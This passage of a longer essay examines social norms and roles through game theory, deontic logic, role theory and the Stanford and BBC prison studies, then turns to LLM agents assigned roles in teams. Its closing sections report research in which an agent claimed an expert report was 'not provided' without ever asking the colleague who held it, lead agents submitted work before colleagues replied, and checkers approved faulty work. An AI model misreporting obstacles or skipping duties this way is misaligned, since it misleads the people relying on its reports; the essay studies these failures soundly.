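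On this theory, a frown can work without hurting because people have learned what frowning means and what usually follows. Researchers could test whether an LLM agent responds in this way by adding records to its memory in which people scold a courier for pressing on, then checking whether the agent becomes less likely to press on itself. The theory also avoids a difficulty that John Lawless, in *Social Norms and Social Practices*, finds in Bicchieri's theory. He argues that it is a mistake to define norms in terms of individuals' attitudes and preferences, as though these came first. Leibo and colleagues begin with people whom a culture has already shaped, though they leave open how the culture arose.

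### Tips, veils and leaking roofs

Customers tip at motorway diners they will never visit again. Fear of punishment can't easily explain this, and the usual reply is that they have internalized the norm and would punish themselves with guilt if they didn't tip. Bicchieri objects that the same people often fail to tip abroad, which would be odd if they had internalized the rule. In her view, they tip where they think tipping is usual and the waiter's expectation is legitimate. Brennan and colleagues can say that these customers share the attitudes behind the norm, but this does not by itself explain why they don't tip abroad. On Leibo and colleagues' account, customers tip at the diner because it resembles other places where they have seen people tip, and a foreign café resembles those places less.

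Anonymity changes what many people do. Bicchieri and Chavez used an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of money and the other can reject it. The proposer could choose $5 each, $8 for themselves and $2 for the other player, or a coin toss between the two. Most participants believed that others would regard both the equal split and the coin toss as fair. Proposers tossed the coin most often when the other player would know they had tossed it. When the other player knew about the coin but couldn't tell whether an unequal offer had come from it, the most common choice was to take the $8. So sanctions matter, even though anonymous tipping shows that some people comply without them. Bicchieri's account allows for both people who comply without sanctions and people who don't, but it doesn't predict how many of each there will be.

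Norms that most people privately dislike are harder to explain with the accountability account. Bicchieri's example is a community where many women would prefer not to wear a veil. Each sees the others wearing one, concludes that they do so out of conviction, and believes that everyone expects the same of her. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which people act alike in public while each wrongly believes their private view is unusual. Similarly, in a survey in Oregon in the early 1970s, all the landlords interviewed said they would let a flat to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would.

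Bicchieri's definition covers the veil because it depends on what each woman believes others think, even if she is wrong. Brennan and colleagues require a significant proportion of the group to have supportive attitudes and a significant proportion to *know* that they do. If a sizeable minority sincerely favours the veil, these conditions may still hold. If almost nobody does, the conditions fail and their definition implies that there is no norm, although women who fear disapproval would feel much the same pressure. The sanction theories still count the veil as a norm as long as people continue to punish women who don't wear it. People may well continue, since experiments by Abbink and colleagues showed that punishment by peers can sustain rules that leave a group worse off. A norm that rests on pluralistic ignorance can collapse quickly once people find out what the others think.

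The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that the Ik, hunter-gatherers who were close to starvation, went to great lengths to avoid having to follow their own norms of sharing food and returning favours. They hunted alone and in secret so that nobody could claim a share. They mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer to help and then expect help in return. Nobody broke the norms, but an observer would have seen few acts of sharing.

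Defining a norm as regular behaviour plus punishment doesn't explain why the Ik mended roofs in the dark, because it implies that they had no norm of reciprocity. Bicchieri can say that the norm existed and that people avoided the situations where it applied. Brennan and colleagues can point to attitudes that everyone knew about. Leibo and colleagues need a pattern of sanctioning, but there is nothing to sanction when nobody offends. They could appeal to memories of earlier disapproval, or to the gossip a refusal would have caused, but their definition doesn't specify how long an unused pattern lasts. The example rests on one anthropologist's interpretation, so it mainly shows what a theory of norms should be able to describe.

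### Convention, moral rule and law

Bicchieri's conditions also separate social norms from other rules. A convention needs only the empirical expectation, because someone who expects others to keep right has enough reason to do the same. A shared habit needs neither expectation, as when people in Pittsburgh expect one another to wear coats in winter but would wear them anyway. In a fashion, only the followers are trying to coordinate, since they want to dress like the trendsetters, who may not care whether anyone copies them. Bicchieri calls such patterns descriptive norms and treats conventions as the special case in which everyone wants to coordinate.

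Unlike a social norm, a moral rule is unconditional. A porter who would stop for the blood sample even if nobody else did, because a patient might die, is following a moral rule. If a colleague stops because the others do, and because they would think badly of anyone who didn't, the colleague is following a social norm. The same rule can therefore be moral for one person and social for another. Bicchieri counts justice as a social norm, since many people would stop dividing things fairly if everyone around them had stopped. Moral rules may be unconditional only in ordinary circumstances, since she admits that people can abandon even the rule against killing where murder has become routine. She cites the recollections of concentration camp survivors and SS officers.

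Laws are written down and have official penalties, while a social norm is informal and may have no penalty at all. A society's norms can also contradict its laws. Bicchieri imagines a country where the law forbids bribery and most people personally condemn it, but where everyone pays bribes and nobody objects. A visitor could not predict how people there behave from the law or from their private convictions.

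### How sharp is the line between norm and convention?

Bicchieri acknowledges that the boundaries are blurred in practice. Casual dress on Fridays is optional in an office, but a Los Angeles gang may punish a member who wears the wrong clothes. Aristocrats in medieval Europe came to use table manners to recognize one another and exclude everyone else. Foot-binding in China may have begun with a single palace dancer and spread until families that refused to bind their daughters' feet could not find husbands for them.

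These histories are compatible with a sharp line that rules sometimes cross. A more serious difficulty comes from Bicchieri's version of the stag hunt, in which each hunter gets 2 if everyone hunts the stag, 1 for catching a hare alone, and 0 for going after the stag when someone else deserts. This is a coordination game, so hunting the stag together is a convention. But if there are ten hunters and each is independently 90 per cent reliable, the chance that the other nine all turn up is only 39 per cent. Hunting the stag then yields 0.77 on average, so the hare is the better choice. The hunters may begin to punish deserters, and Bicchieri says that the convention may then become a full social norm. This contradicts her claim that a social norm never solves a game that was a coordination game from the start.

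The line between social norms and conventions also depends on payoffs that nobody can measure precisely. In the prisoner's dilemma above, defecting against a cooperator brings 3. If it brought 2.1, cooperation would still need a social norm, but at 1.9 mutual cooperation would be an equilibrium without one and would count as a convention under Bicchieri's definition. No hospital could say which figure describes its couriers. Leibo and colleagues similarly complain that, in game theory generally, small changes in the numbers can alter the result and modellers seldom have good grounds for choosing them. In their own theory, this distinction largely disappears, because a norm is itself a product of conventions about what to punish.

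Asking which expectations a rule depends on is still useful. Suppose the porters learn that none of their colleagues thinks anyone is obliged to keep right or to stop for urgent loads, although everyone still does both. They would probably continue to keep right to avoid collisions, but it is much less certain that they would continue to stop for urgent loads.

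## Roles: positions that carry a set of norms

Many norms apply to people through their roles. The rule about stopping for urgent loads, for example, applies to couriers but not to a surgeon walking down the same corridor, and a porter who gives up courier work at noon is no longer subject to it. A role gives its holder permissions and powers as well as duties.

### Role, status, identity and task

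The sociologist Robert Merton distinguished a *status*, such as medical student, from the behaviour that others expect of whoever occupies it. Because "status" also means prestige in everyday English, it is simpler to use "role" for both the position and its norms. Combining them loses little, since a position without expectations would not guide anyone.

Computer scientists need to distinguish sharply between what something is and what role it holds. EDM Council's *Ontological research on roles* quotes definitions from two ontologies, which are formal vocabularies for the kinds of things that exist. In one, a role exists because its bearer is in circumstances it didn't have to be in, and losing the role leaves the bearer physically unchanged. In the other, something can stop holding the role, and the role's definition has to refer to another concept. "Courier" fits both definitions, because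 a cart that stops being a courier is physically unchanged, and "courier" can't be defined without mentioning loads. "Machine" doesn't fit, because the cart can't stop being a machine.

An identity is an agent's understanding of who or what it is. A retired surgeon may still think of herself as a surgeon, and a porter may fill in as inspector for a week without feeling like one.

A role differs from a task, which ends when the work is done. "Take this linen to ward 4" is a task, while the courier role continues after the delivery and includes duties between loads, such as answering the dispatcher. If the hospital sends a cleaning robot with the linen because every cart is busy, the robot has a courier's task but not the role, so a rule addressed to couriers doesn't require it to stop for a blood sample. A hospital that wants it to stop has to make it a courier for the trip or address the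 rule to anyone with a routine load.

### The role set

Merton introduced the term *role set* in 1957 for the relationships that come with a single status. A medical student deals with patients, nurses and senior doctors, and each group expects something different of her. A patient may want a frank answer about a test result, a nurse may want her to record what she has done, and the senior doctor may want her to leave the result for him to explain. Merton's *status set* is all the positions one person holds. The same student may also be a wife, a mother and a member of a political party.

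Role sets complicate Bicchieri's account of social norms. In her examples, the people whose expectations matter are often in the same position as the person who has to comply, as two couriers would be. With roles, many of these expectations come from people in other positions. Ward nurses expect couriers to stop for urgent loads, although nurses never have to stop a cart themselves. A courier might therefore form an empirical expectation by watching other couriers and a normative expectation by listening to nurses. If couriers would stop whether or not their colleagues did, the rule would still belong to the role but would not be a social norm in Bicchieri's sense.

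### The logic of appropriateness

The organisation theorists James March and Johan Olsen describe two ways of deciding how to act in a situation. Under a *logic of consequences*, people estimate what each option would lead to and choose the one whose results they prefer. Under a *logic of appropriateness*, they work out what kind of situation they are in, which of their roles or identities applies, and what that role requires. A courier following the first logic compares the delay from stopping with the risk of a complaint. A courier following the second sees an urgent load, remembers that she is a courier, and stops. Olsen and March write in *The logic of appropriateness* that people follow such rules because they see them as natural, rightful, expected and legitimate. The rules are not necessarily good, and Olsen and March accept that the same logic can lie behind blood feuds and ethnic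 cleansing.

Most actions probably involve both logics, and *The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders* (March and Olsen, 1998) discusses four ways the two might be related. In one, people follow whichever logic is clearer, so a courier who knows the rule but can't guess the consequences follows the rule. In another, people use one logic to decide the main question and the other to decide the details, as when the rule requires a courier to stop and she calculates where stopping would be least inconvenient. In a third, people begin with calculation and shift towards rules as they gain experience. A new courier may stop to avoid complaints, and a year later stop because she sees it as part of being a courier.

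Finally, each logic may be a special case of the other. Bicchieri's utility function makes a rule part of a calculation by subtracting utility for breaking it. A defender of appropriateness can answer that some roles, such as a trader's, require calculation. If each side can redescribe the other's examples, no one can tell from a single action which logic produced it. For a similar reason, the political scientist Kjell Goldmann doubts that the distinction is very useful.

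*Bringing the Logic of Appropriateness into the Lab* (2021) observes that earlier work on the subject had mostly clarified concepts or explained behaviour after the fact, and proposes an experimental method. One option is to hold the consequences fixed and change only the role. An experimenter could offer two groups of porters the same pay and risk of complaint, but call one group couriers and the other inspectors. If the groups behaved differently, that would be evidence that they were acting on what seemed appropriate to their role, unless the titles had also changed what the porters expected from everyone else. Experiments that assign roles to people or to AI agents come close to this design.

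### How a role implies norms

Dignum (2022), in *Social Practices*, provides a formal version of the step from role to duty. A social practice is a shared and routine way of doing something, such as taking children to school, with its own roles, places and expected actions. The formalization needs four building blocks:

- play(a, r, c) means that agent a plays role r in context c. It can be true only while the context lasts, and only if the context includes that role.
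- Bₐ(φ) means that a believes φ.
- [x]V means that a violation, V, holds after x, however x turns out.
- O(a : γ) means that a has an obligation to do γ. It stands for [not a : γ]V, so if a does not do γ, there is a violation.

An obligation addressed to a role has four parts: the role r, a triggering condition φ, a required action γ, and a further duty ρ for anyone who fails to do γ. It is written O(r, φ, γ, ρ), and it holds when the following is true of every agent a:

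play(a, r) ∧ Bₐ(φ) → O(a : γ) ∧ [not a : γ] O(a : ρ)

The hospital's rule about urgent loads fits this pattern.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| c | context | today's deliveries |
| a | agent | cart 7 |
| r | role | courier |
| φ | triggering condition | an urgent load needs to get past |
| γ | required action | pull over |
| V | violation | a breach of the rule |
| ρ | further duty | report the delay to the dispatcher |

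At nine o'clock the dispatcher registers cart 7 as a courier, which makes play(cart 7, courier, today's deliveries) true. At twenty past, the cart reads the tag on a blood sample behind it and comes to believe that an urgent load needs to get past. Both conditions to the left of the arrow now hold, so the cart has an obligation to pull over. If it keeps going, it commits a violation and acquires a second obligation, to report the delay. Failing to report would be another violation.

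At noon a porter called Ana takes over from cart 7. Nobody has to write a rule for her, because the obligation already covers every agent that plays the courier role. The obligation is conditional, and Ana meets one of its conditions when play(Ana, courier, today's deliveries) becomes true. From then on, an urgent load creates the same duty for her as it did for the cart.

The formula depends on what the agent believes, not on what is true. A cart with a broken tag reader has no duty to pull over because it never forms the belief, while one that misreads a bag of linen as blood does. This seems fair to an agent that makes an honest mistake, but it also rewards one that avoids finding out, much as the Ik mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer to help. A hospital could address this with a second norm that requires couriers to keep their readers switched on.

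Dignum acknowledges that these obligations fall due the moment they become active. That suits pulling over, but "deliver the linen by four" needs a way to represent deadlines. The formula also binds each courier separately, so "a courier must fetch the noon samples" would become a duty for every courier in the building, when one would be enough.

The formula doesn't refer to what other couriers do, so Ana is still obliged to pull over even if all her colleagues have stopped doing so. On Bicchieri's account, she might well lose her willingness to comply in that case. The two accounts are compatible because Dignum's formula describes what the role requires, while Bicchieri's conditions describe when people are prepared to do it.

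### Permissions and powers

A role also permits its holder to do things. In Dignum's logic, an action is prohibited if doing it always leads to a violation, and permitted if it isn't prohibited. Couriers therefore have permission to use the service lift if at least one way of using it breaks no rule. This kind of permission is weak because it doesn't oblige anyone else to make room. The transport robots at St. Olavs Hospital, which made a nurse and her patient get out of a lift, had more than permission in this sense. To give couriers a right of way through norms, the hospital would have to require everyone else to make way for them.

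A power is an ability to change what other people are obliged to do. The usual way to represent one is a *counts-as* rule, which the philosopher John Searle expressed as "X counts as Y in context C". For example, marking a ballot paper counts as voting if it is done in a polling station. In Dignum's version, the rule applies to whoever holds a role. If a lecturer raising her hand counts as starting the lecture, then it has all the effects of starting the lecture, and everyone involved believes that it does. It can also have other effects, such as her hand being in the air.

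Suppose a message from the dispatcher counts as an order, and couriers are obliged to carry out orders. When the dispatcher types "Cart 7 to ward 4", the first rule makes the message an order. The cart comes to believe it has received an order, and the obligation then applies to it. A nurse could type the same words, and hospital policy might permit her to, but her message would only be a request. If the courier were an LLM agent, both messages would arrive as text, so the software around the model would need a reliable way to show the agent who sent each one.

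Having a power is different from having permission to use it. The hospital may forbid the dispatcher to send carts into a ward during visiting hours. If he sends one anyway, he breaks a rule, but his message is still an order and the cart still has to go.

Read strictly, Dignum's requirement that everyone involved share the belief means that the dispatcher loses his power as soon as one new courier arrives who hasn't heard that his messages are orders. In *Structuring Organizations by Means of Roles Using the Agent Metaphor*, Boella and van der Torre avoid this difficulty by treating a counts-as rule as a belief of the organisation. If the message counts as an order under the hospital's rules, it is one, whatever a newcomer thinks, though the newcomer might still have an excuse for ignoring it.

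### Roles as agents, as code and as run-time assignments

Boella and van der Torre propose that people and programs can coordinate by describing an organisation as if it had beliefs, though it doesn't literally have them. They call organisations, departments and roles "socially constructed agents", to which others attribute beliefs, desires and goals. Real agents attribute these attitudes to the organisation, the organisation attributes some to its departments, and the departments attribute some to their roles. The process stops there because a role has no further social parts. A real agent, human or software, plays the role.

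Describing a role by its goals gives more guidance than listing steps. Suppose the dispatcher's instructions don't cover what to do when both lifts fail. If the role has the goal of getting urgent loads through first, the dispatcher can work out that the one porter free to use the stairs should take the blood and leave the linen. The role's goals are separate from the player's own. A cart whose owner is paid by the trip can play the role of a courier whose goal is safe delivery. The cart doesn't need any goals of its own, because Boella and van der Torre require only that its behaviour conform to the role.

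Their approach also implies that roles depend on organisations. A company that no longer exists can't have a chief executive, whereas an engine part still exists after someone takes the engine apart. Boella and Van Der Torre (2007), in *The ontological properties of social roles in multi-agent systems*, accordingly treat being defined within the definition of an institution as a defining property of roles. They also allow roles to play other roles. For example, a hospital might decide that the senior nurse on duty is always the inspector, so that the inspector changes with every shift without anyone having to appoint a new one.

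The 2004 model links each role to exactly one player, so a hospital with 30 couriers needs 30 courier roles. Dignum's logic lets any number of agents play the same role.

The computer scientists Nick Tinnemeier, Mehdi Dastani and John-Jules Meyer treated roles as something a programmer writes into the organisation, separately from the agents that will fill them. *Organisation Oriented Programming of MAS* (2009) describes Moise, a model in the same tradition that divides the description of an organisation into three parts. The structural part lists groups and roles, how many agents may hold each role, and which roles one agent may combine. The functional part covers goals and plans, and the deontic part covers norms. A hospital could use the structural part to specify that each shift has one dispatcher and that no courier may also be the inspector, since a courier would then be checking its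 own trips. Nobody has to speculate about what a role believes, and a programmer can check the rules before any agent joins. However, the programmer has to foresee the situations that matter.

A system can also assign roles while it is running. When a cart breaks down, the software in charge may make another agent a courier for an hour. With LLM agents, this can be as simple as adding a sentence to the prompt, such as "You are the inspector." The model may have learned a good deal about what inspectors do in training, even if nobody has listed the duties. But the sentence doesn't give the agent an inspector's powers. The agent can take cart 7 out of service only if the other agents and the hospital's software treat its messages as decisions rather than opinions.

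### Does holding a role give someone a reason to follow its norms?

People often justify what they do by pointing to their position, as when an official says she was only doing her job. The argument seems to have three steps, each open to objection: she occupies a role, the role carries certain norms, and she therefore has a reason to follow them.

Many people never chose the role they occupy, including sisters and most citizens, who acquired citizenship at birth. Someone who collapses in the street also acquires a role without choosing it, which the sociologist Talcott Parsons called the *sick role*. As EBSCO's *Structural-Functional Analysis of Health and Medicine* describes it, others excuse a sick person from normal duties such as work and do not blame them for the illness, but expect them to seek medical help. It is hard to deny that such people occupy their roles, so the objection is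 stronger against the conclusion that they have a reason to do what their roles demand.

The second step assumes that a role has a definite set of norms, but a role's written rules may defeat its purpose. Suppose couriers have to deliver loads in the order they were requested, and following that rule would leave an antidote waiting behind a trolley of linen. Raffel (1999), in *Revisiting Role Theory*, quotes the sociologist Richard Hilbert's view that being competent in a role includes knowing the limits of its prescriptions and when to abandon them. This describes an experienced courier well, but it is risky advice for anyone else. The linen might be for an operating theatre where a patient is already under anaesthetic, which the dispatcher knows and the courier doesn't. A reasonable compromise would be to require couriers to call the dispatcher whenever a rule seems to defeat its purpose,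 and to let the dispatcher, who has more information, decide whether to make an exception.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Whipping people was part of an overseer's role on a slave plantation, but this gave him no moral reason to whip anyone. He may have had a prudential reason, because he would have lost his job otherwise. Dignum's logic has the same gap, since it shows only that an action leads to a violation. Someone still has to explain why the agent should care about violations or, if the agent is a cart, program it to avoid them.

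Michael Hardimon tried to fill this gap in his 1994 paper "Role Obligations". Simmons (2000), in *External Justifications and Institutional Roles*, quotes his definition of a role obligation as a moral requirement that attaches to an institutional role. The role's function fixes the obligation's content, and its "normative force flows from the role". Hardimon opposed what he called the standard view, that people acquire the obligations of a job by accepting it, while the obligations of unchosen roles are highly problematic if they exist at all. He thought this view distorts morality and misses something vital even about jobs, which is that people who identify with a role treat its norms as reasons. A judge who identifies with being a judge follows the evidence because that is what judges do, without thinking back to when she accepted the appointment.

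Hardimon proposed a test of *reflective acceptability* for unchosen roles. People should step back from the role and ask whether anybody ought to occupy it. The overseer's role fails the test. A sister's role presumably passes, and if it does, her obligations to her brother are real even though she never agreed to them.

A. John Simmons replies that the standard view, properly stated, is standard because it is true. The version Hardimon attacked is a very simple voluntarism, on which people have only the institutional obligations they have freely promised or contracted to perform. Simmons's own position, as his chapter's title suggests, is that the justification for a role's demands must come from outside the role. The fact that an institution assigns its members a duty doesn't by itself give them a moral reason to perform it.

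Suppose the residents of a street create the role of snow warden, who clears the pavement for elderly neighbours, and declare that whoever lives at number 12 holds it. The role is useful and humane, and most people would agree on reflection that somebody ought to fill it. The woman at number 12, who never agreed to this, could still reasonably ask why it should be her. If reflective acceptability were enough to create an obligation, she would have one, which seems wrong. Hardimon could restrict his account to roles people are born into, such as family roles and citizenship, but he would then have to explain why birth creates an obligation when an address does not.

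Family roles are harder for Simmons. Many people think that a woman should visit her brother in hospital because he is her brother. Simmons could appeal to outside considerations, such as gratitude for past help or her brother's reliance on her. These would cover most real cases, but they make her being his sister almost incidental, which is not how most sisters see it. Following Hume, Dannenberg argues in *Everywhere Chimerical* that such obligations derive from the rules of important social practices, which people follow out of a felt reverence or regard, and that obligations need not be inescapable to be genuine. This fits the devoted sister well, but its implications for a sister who feels no such regard are less clear.

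Simmons seems to be right that occupying a role is never a sufficient moral reason. Even Hardimon's own test adds a premise, that a role binds only if it is a good one. But voluntarism needs a further premise too, because agreement can't justify every duty that a role contains. If the overseer had signed a contract, he still would have had no moral reason to use the whip. The argument from roles works best when the role is decent, the person freely accepts it and other people rely on them, as when Ana agrees to be a courier and a ward is waiting for the blood she is to deliver.

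### Holding, knowing, complying and endorsing

A courier who fails to pull over may not have learned the rule, may know it and ignore it, or may not be a courier at all. Four things that usually go together can come apart:

- **Holding** a role means occupying the position, which is what play(a, r, c) represents.
- **Knowing** its norms means being aware that the role requires γ when φ is true. This differs from believing that φ is true now. A new courier may see the blood sample perfectly well and not know that it matters.
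- **Complying** means doing γ when the norm requires it.
- **Endorsing** the norms means thinking that they are good ones, or at least that they deserve to be followed.

An impostor in a porter's uniform can know the norms of the role and follow them without being a porter. A cart programmed to pull over complies without knowing the norm exists. Ana may comply every day while thinking the rule is badly designed, and a colleague may sincerely endorse it but break it whenever he is late.

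Training can affect some of these more than others. The encyclopedia article *Medical Personnel* reports that a 1957 study of medical education at Columbia University, by Merton and others, sought to show that students come to think of themselves as doctors and learn to cope with uncertainty. But students see their education differently from their teachers, a difference the article connects with research at the University of Kansas. So a student can come to think of herself as a doctor without accepting her teachers' view of what a student should be doing.

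Explaining the rule again helps a courier who doesn't know it, but not one who does. The Danish porters who shut robots in locked rooms, for example, presumably knew what the hospital expected of them. A penalty can make an unwilling courier comply, but it gives him no reason to endorse the rule, and he may stop complying when no one is checking.

### When one agent's roles conflict

*Role conflict* arises when two roles make incompatible demands on the same person, while *role strain* arises from competing demands within a single role. The medical student caught between her patient and the senior doctor experiences role strain. The terms are easy to confuse. EBSCO's *Role Conflict and Role Strain* draws this distinction, but its example of strain is a parent overwhelmed by childcare and a job, which looks more like role conflict.

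Suppose Ana is both a courier and the fire warden for the basement. The fire alarm goes off while she is taking blood to an operating theatre. As a courier, she has to deliver an urgent load without stopping. As a warden, she has to stay at the basement stairs until everyone is out. In Dignum's notation, [not deliver]V₁ and [not stay]V₂ are both true, and she can't do both, so whatever she does leads to at least one violation. Dignum's logic allows this conflict, but standard deontic logic, the best-known logic of obligation, rules out contradictory obligations by definition and so has trouble describing her situation.

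What she should do is less clear. The logic of appropriateness gives her two answers, one for each role, and any rule for choosing between them needs a ranking that neither role provides. The hospital could have used something like Moise to declare the two roles incompatible, but with only one porter on duty, the basement would then have had no warden.

Dignum's formalization contains a partial answer, perhaps by accident. A role's norms apply through the most specific context active at the time. If the evacuation counts as a smaller context within the night shift, only the warden's norms apply to Ana until it ends. This removes the conflict from the formalization, but the patient still needs the blood. If the evacuation and the shift merely overlap, both sets of norms apply and the conflict remains. If Ana then stays at the stairs, she breaks the courier's rule, and breaking it obliges her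 to tell the dispatcher at once that the blood is still in the basement, so he has a chance to send someone else for it.

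## What people and AI agents do when given a role

Ana has a courier's duties once she takes over from cart 7, but she may not carry them out. Psychologists have tested how far a role changes behaviour by making volunteers guards and prisoners in mock prisons, and computer scientists now study whether LLM agents keep to the roles that developers write for them. The evidence suggests that a title alone changes behaviour less than people often assume, and that much depends on what else its holder hears.

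### The Stanford prison experiment

In August 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo and his team built a mock prison in a basement corridor at Stanford University. Haney, Banks and Zimbardo report in *Interpersonal Dynamics in a Simulated Prison* that 75 men answered a newspaper advertisement offering $15 a day. The team picked the 24 who seemed most stable and mature and randomly assigned half to be guards and half to be prisoners. Of these, eleven guards and ten prisoners took part. The guards worked eight-hour shifts in khaki uniforms and mirrored sunglasses, and carried night sticks. Police officers arrested the prisoners at home. The prisoners then stayed in the cells day and night, wearing numbered smocks and a chain around one ankle.

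Zimbardo had planned to run the study for up to two weeks but stopped it after six days. Half the prisoners had become so distressed that the team released them early. The researchers judged that at least a third of the guards had become far more aggressive than anyone would normally expect in a simulation. They said they had given the guards "only minimal guidelines" to keep reasonable order and not use physical violence. In another paper they called the guards' aggression a "natural" consequence of wearing the uniform and using the power that came with it.

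Random assignment makes it hard to attribute the guards' behavior to their personalities. But every guard received a briefing and a supervisor along with the title, so the design can't show which of these mattered. The guards also behaved very differently from one another. If only a third became very aggressive, about seven of the eleven did not. Zimbardo later described some guards as tough but fair and others as siding with the prisoners.

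### What the archive showed

Thibault Le Texier examined the archive of the Stanford prison experiment and published his findings in 2018 and 2019. Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel, in *Rethinking the Nature of Cruelty* (2019), draw on his work and on a recording he pointed out to them. Before the prisoners arrived, Zimbardo told the guards that they could create boredom, some fear, and a sense that the guards completely controlled the prisoners' lives. The "warden", an undergraduate research assistant, then spent five or six hours with the guards and told them to give orders rather than make requests. When one guard worried about where this might lead, the warden mentioned a nearby health centre.

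The coaching of guards continued during the Stanford Prison Experiment. One guard wrote afterwards that the warden or Zimbardo had told him to be tough on Wednesday, after Tuesday's leniency. Another credited the warden with "very good sado-creative ideas". Eleven of the prison's 17 rules were copied from an earlier mock prison that the warden had run, although the usual account was that the guards had written the rules themselves.

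In the recorded meeting, the warden asked a guard who had been holding back to be tougher and act like "the stereotype Guard". The guard answered that the many police officers he had met behaved in many different ways. The warden also said "we", "us" or "our" 57 times, about once every 30 words, and argued that a convincing prison would help the cause of reform. Haslam and colleagues call this *identity leadership*, in which a leader persuades people that they belong to the same group, that its cause is noble and that harsh behaviour serves that cause.

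The archive disproves the claim that the guards had little guidance. It is weaker evidence for identity leadership, a theory that two of the three authors had proposed before the archive went online. The tape records the warden's appeals to this guard, who kept resisting, so it can't show that such appeals worked on the others. The recordings also cover less than a tenth of the study.

*Statement from Philip Zimbardo* defends the Stanford prison experiment as a cautionary tale about "the power of social roles and external pressures". The archival evidence that guards were coached doesn't contradict this broader claim, since coaching is an external pressure, but it undermines the original claim about roles alone.

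A 1979 study by Lovibond, Mithiran and Adams comes closer to a controlled test than the Stanford prison experiment. They kept the mock prison and the title of guard but trained guards to take different approaches to the job. Only authoritarian instructions produced behaviour like that at Stanford. Guards who had learned to respect prisoners as individuals and involve them in decisions were far less aggressive, and so were their prisoners.

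### The BBC prison study

In December 2001 Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam built another mock prison in a north London film studio, and the BBC filmed the experiment. They chose 15 men from 332 applicants and sorted them into five groups of three with similar scores for authoritarianism, racism and social dominance, then randomly made one man in each group a guard (Reicher and Haslam, 2006, *Rethinking the psychology of tyranny*). The five guards had the keys, better food, a surveillance station and an isolation cell. The experimenters asked them to keep the institution running smoothly and to write its rules and punishments, but gave them no advice on how to do this.

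Several guards were wary of using their authority, and the five guards never agreed on how to run the prison. Reicher and Haslam had expected them to embrace their role from the start, because it was the better position. The prisoners at first competed for a promotion to guard. After one of them got it on Day 3, the experimenters announced that nobody else would change groups, and the remaining prisoners began to work together. The next day, one threw his lunch plate to the floor and his cellmates joined in with demands. Some guards wanted to punish them and others wanted to make concessions. One guard ended the matter by agreeing to hand over a cigarette. On the evening of Day 6, prisoners broke out of their cell and occupied the guards' quarters, which ended the regime.

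The men then set up a commune, but it was in trouble by its second morning. Three former prisoners and a former guard planned a much harsher prison with themselves in charge. So most of the men who were most eager to be tough guards had been assigned to be prisoners.

Every day the participants rated how closely they identified with each group. The prisoners' identification with their own group rose significantly. The guards' fell, but with so few guards the fall was not statistically significant. The guards' willingness to do more than their duties required did not change significantly either. Turner (2006) interprets the study as showing that the prisoners accepted their assigned identity and the guards rejected theirs. "Rejected" seems a little strong for men who remained willing to help run the prison. They accepted some of the role's work but couldn't agree on what else it required.

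The BBC study is a good counterexample to the claim that people slide naturally into a powerful role, but it doesn't show that guards usually hold back. The experimenters had selected men with low scores for aggression and authoritarianism, and all of them had consented to constant surveillance, which may have made the guards more careful. The study also differed from the Stanford prison experiment in too many ways to attribute the contrast to the briefing alone. The leading researchers from both teams later issued a joint statement that called both studies valid (Zimbardo, Haney and colleagues, 2018).

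### How an LLM agent receives a role

A developer usually assigns a role to an LLM agent in a written instruction that the model receives before the task. The instruction may list duties or give only a title. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a file that described its role and the person or organisation it acted for. Each agent also had its own documents, tools and passwords, which the others couldn't see.

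When a prompt gives a model only a role, such as "You are the inspector", the model relies on what it learned in training, which can include norms that nobody has written down. Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can put into words, from implicit norms, which guide behaviour but are hard to state. They suggest that people follow explicit norms by attending to them and implicit ones by completing learned patterns. In the same way, a model trained on many texts in which inspectors ask for records and distrust excuses will probably write like those inspectors.

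This kind of inference can't supply local rules. General text wouldn't reveal, for example, that this hospital's inspector has to warn a cart's owner before taking the cart out of service. A model could also pick up the wrong norms if most of the inspectors it had read about were detectives. Leibo and colleagues offer their theory as an account of human behaviour, so whether it applies to a particular model still needs testing.

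### Do agents in teams keep to their roles?

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the failures of teams of LLM agents into 14 types. The paper's later version includes more than 1,600 annotated records from seven software frameworks, though the classification came from a close analysis of 150. Acting outside the assigned role, which the paper labels "disobey role specification", accounts for only 1.5 per cent of the failures, compared with 15.7 per cent for repeating steps and 11.8 per cent for disobeying the task's instructions.

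The figure is a share of failures, not the rate at which agents leave their roles. It also covers only one way of failing in a role. A checking agent that approves a faulty program has stayed in its role but performed it badly, and the taxonomy has separate categories for this. Missing or incomplete checks make up 8.2 per cent of failures and incorrect checks 9.1 per cent. LLM agents therefore seem much less likely to take over another agent's role than to perform their own badly.

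Later figures add little evidence. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) also gives 1.5 per cent, but probably from the same count, because its other percentages closely match the earlier ones. *Maat* (2026), which describes software for checking work as agents hand it over, omits the shares for individual failures because they had changed between revisions of the taxonomy. Figures for small categories also depend on who does the labelling. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that LLM judges can disagree about the detailed cause of a failure even with the same inputs and definitions.

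Shekkizhar and colleagues found newer evidence of neglected duties in more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios, with agents built on models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Lead agents could look up their colleagues in a directory, but often contacted none of them. The most important factor was whether the task description identified the colleague who had a missing document. One agent working on an antitrust case said an expert's report was "not provided", although it had never contacted the colleague who had it. Lead agents also routinely submitted their work before colleagues had replied. No agent in any run checked a colleague's factual claim against a source. A competent human coordinator would probably take some of these missing steps without being asked, so being made lead evidently didn't give the agents all the habits expected of the role.

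A role may change an agent's tone without improving its work. Shekkizhar and colleagues scored the final document separately from the agent's conduct, because an agent can produce a correct document while leaking confidential information. But they varied the scenario, the communication protocol, the model and its harness, and didn't vary the role by itself. Cemri and colleagues observed in 2025 that teams of agents often did little better than single agents on popular benchmarks. This suggests that dividing work among agents with different titles didn't reliably improve it, although a team differs from a single agent in more than its roles. A better test would give one model the same tasks under several titles and have graders mark the answers for accuracy without seeing the titles.

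### When a role conflicts with what a model learned in training

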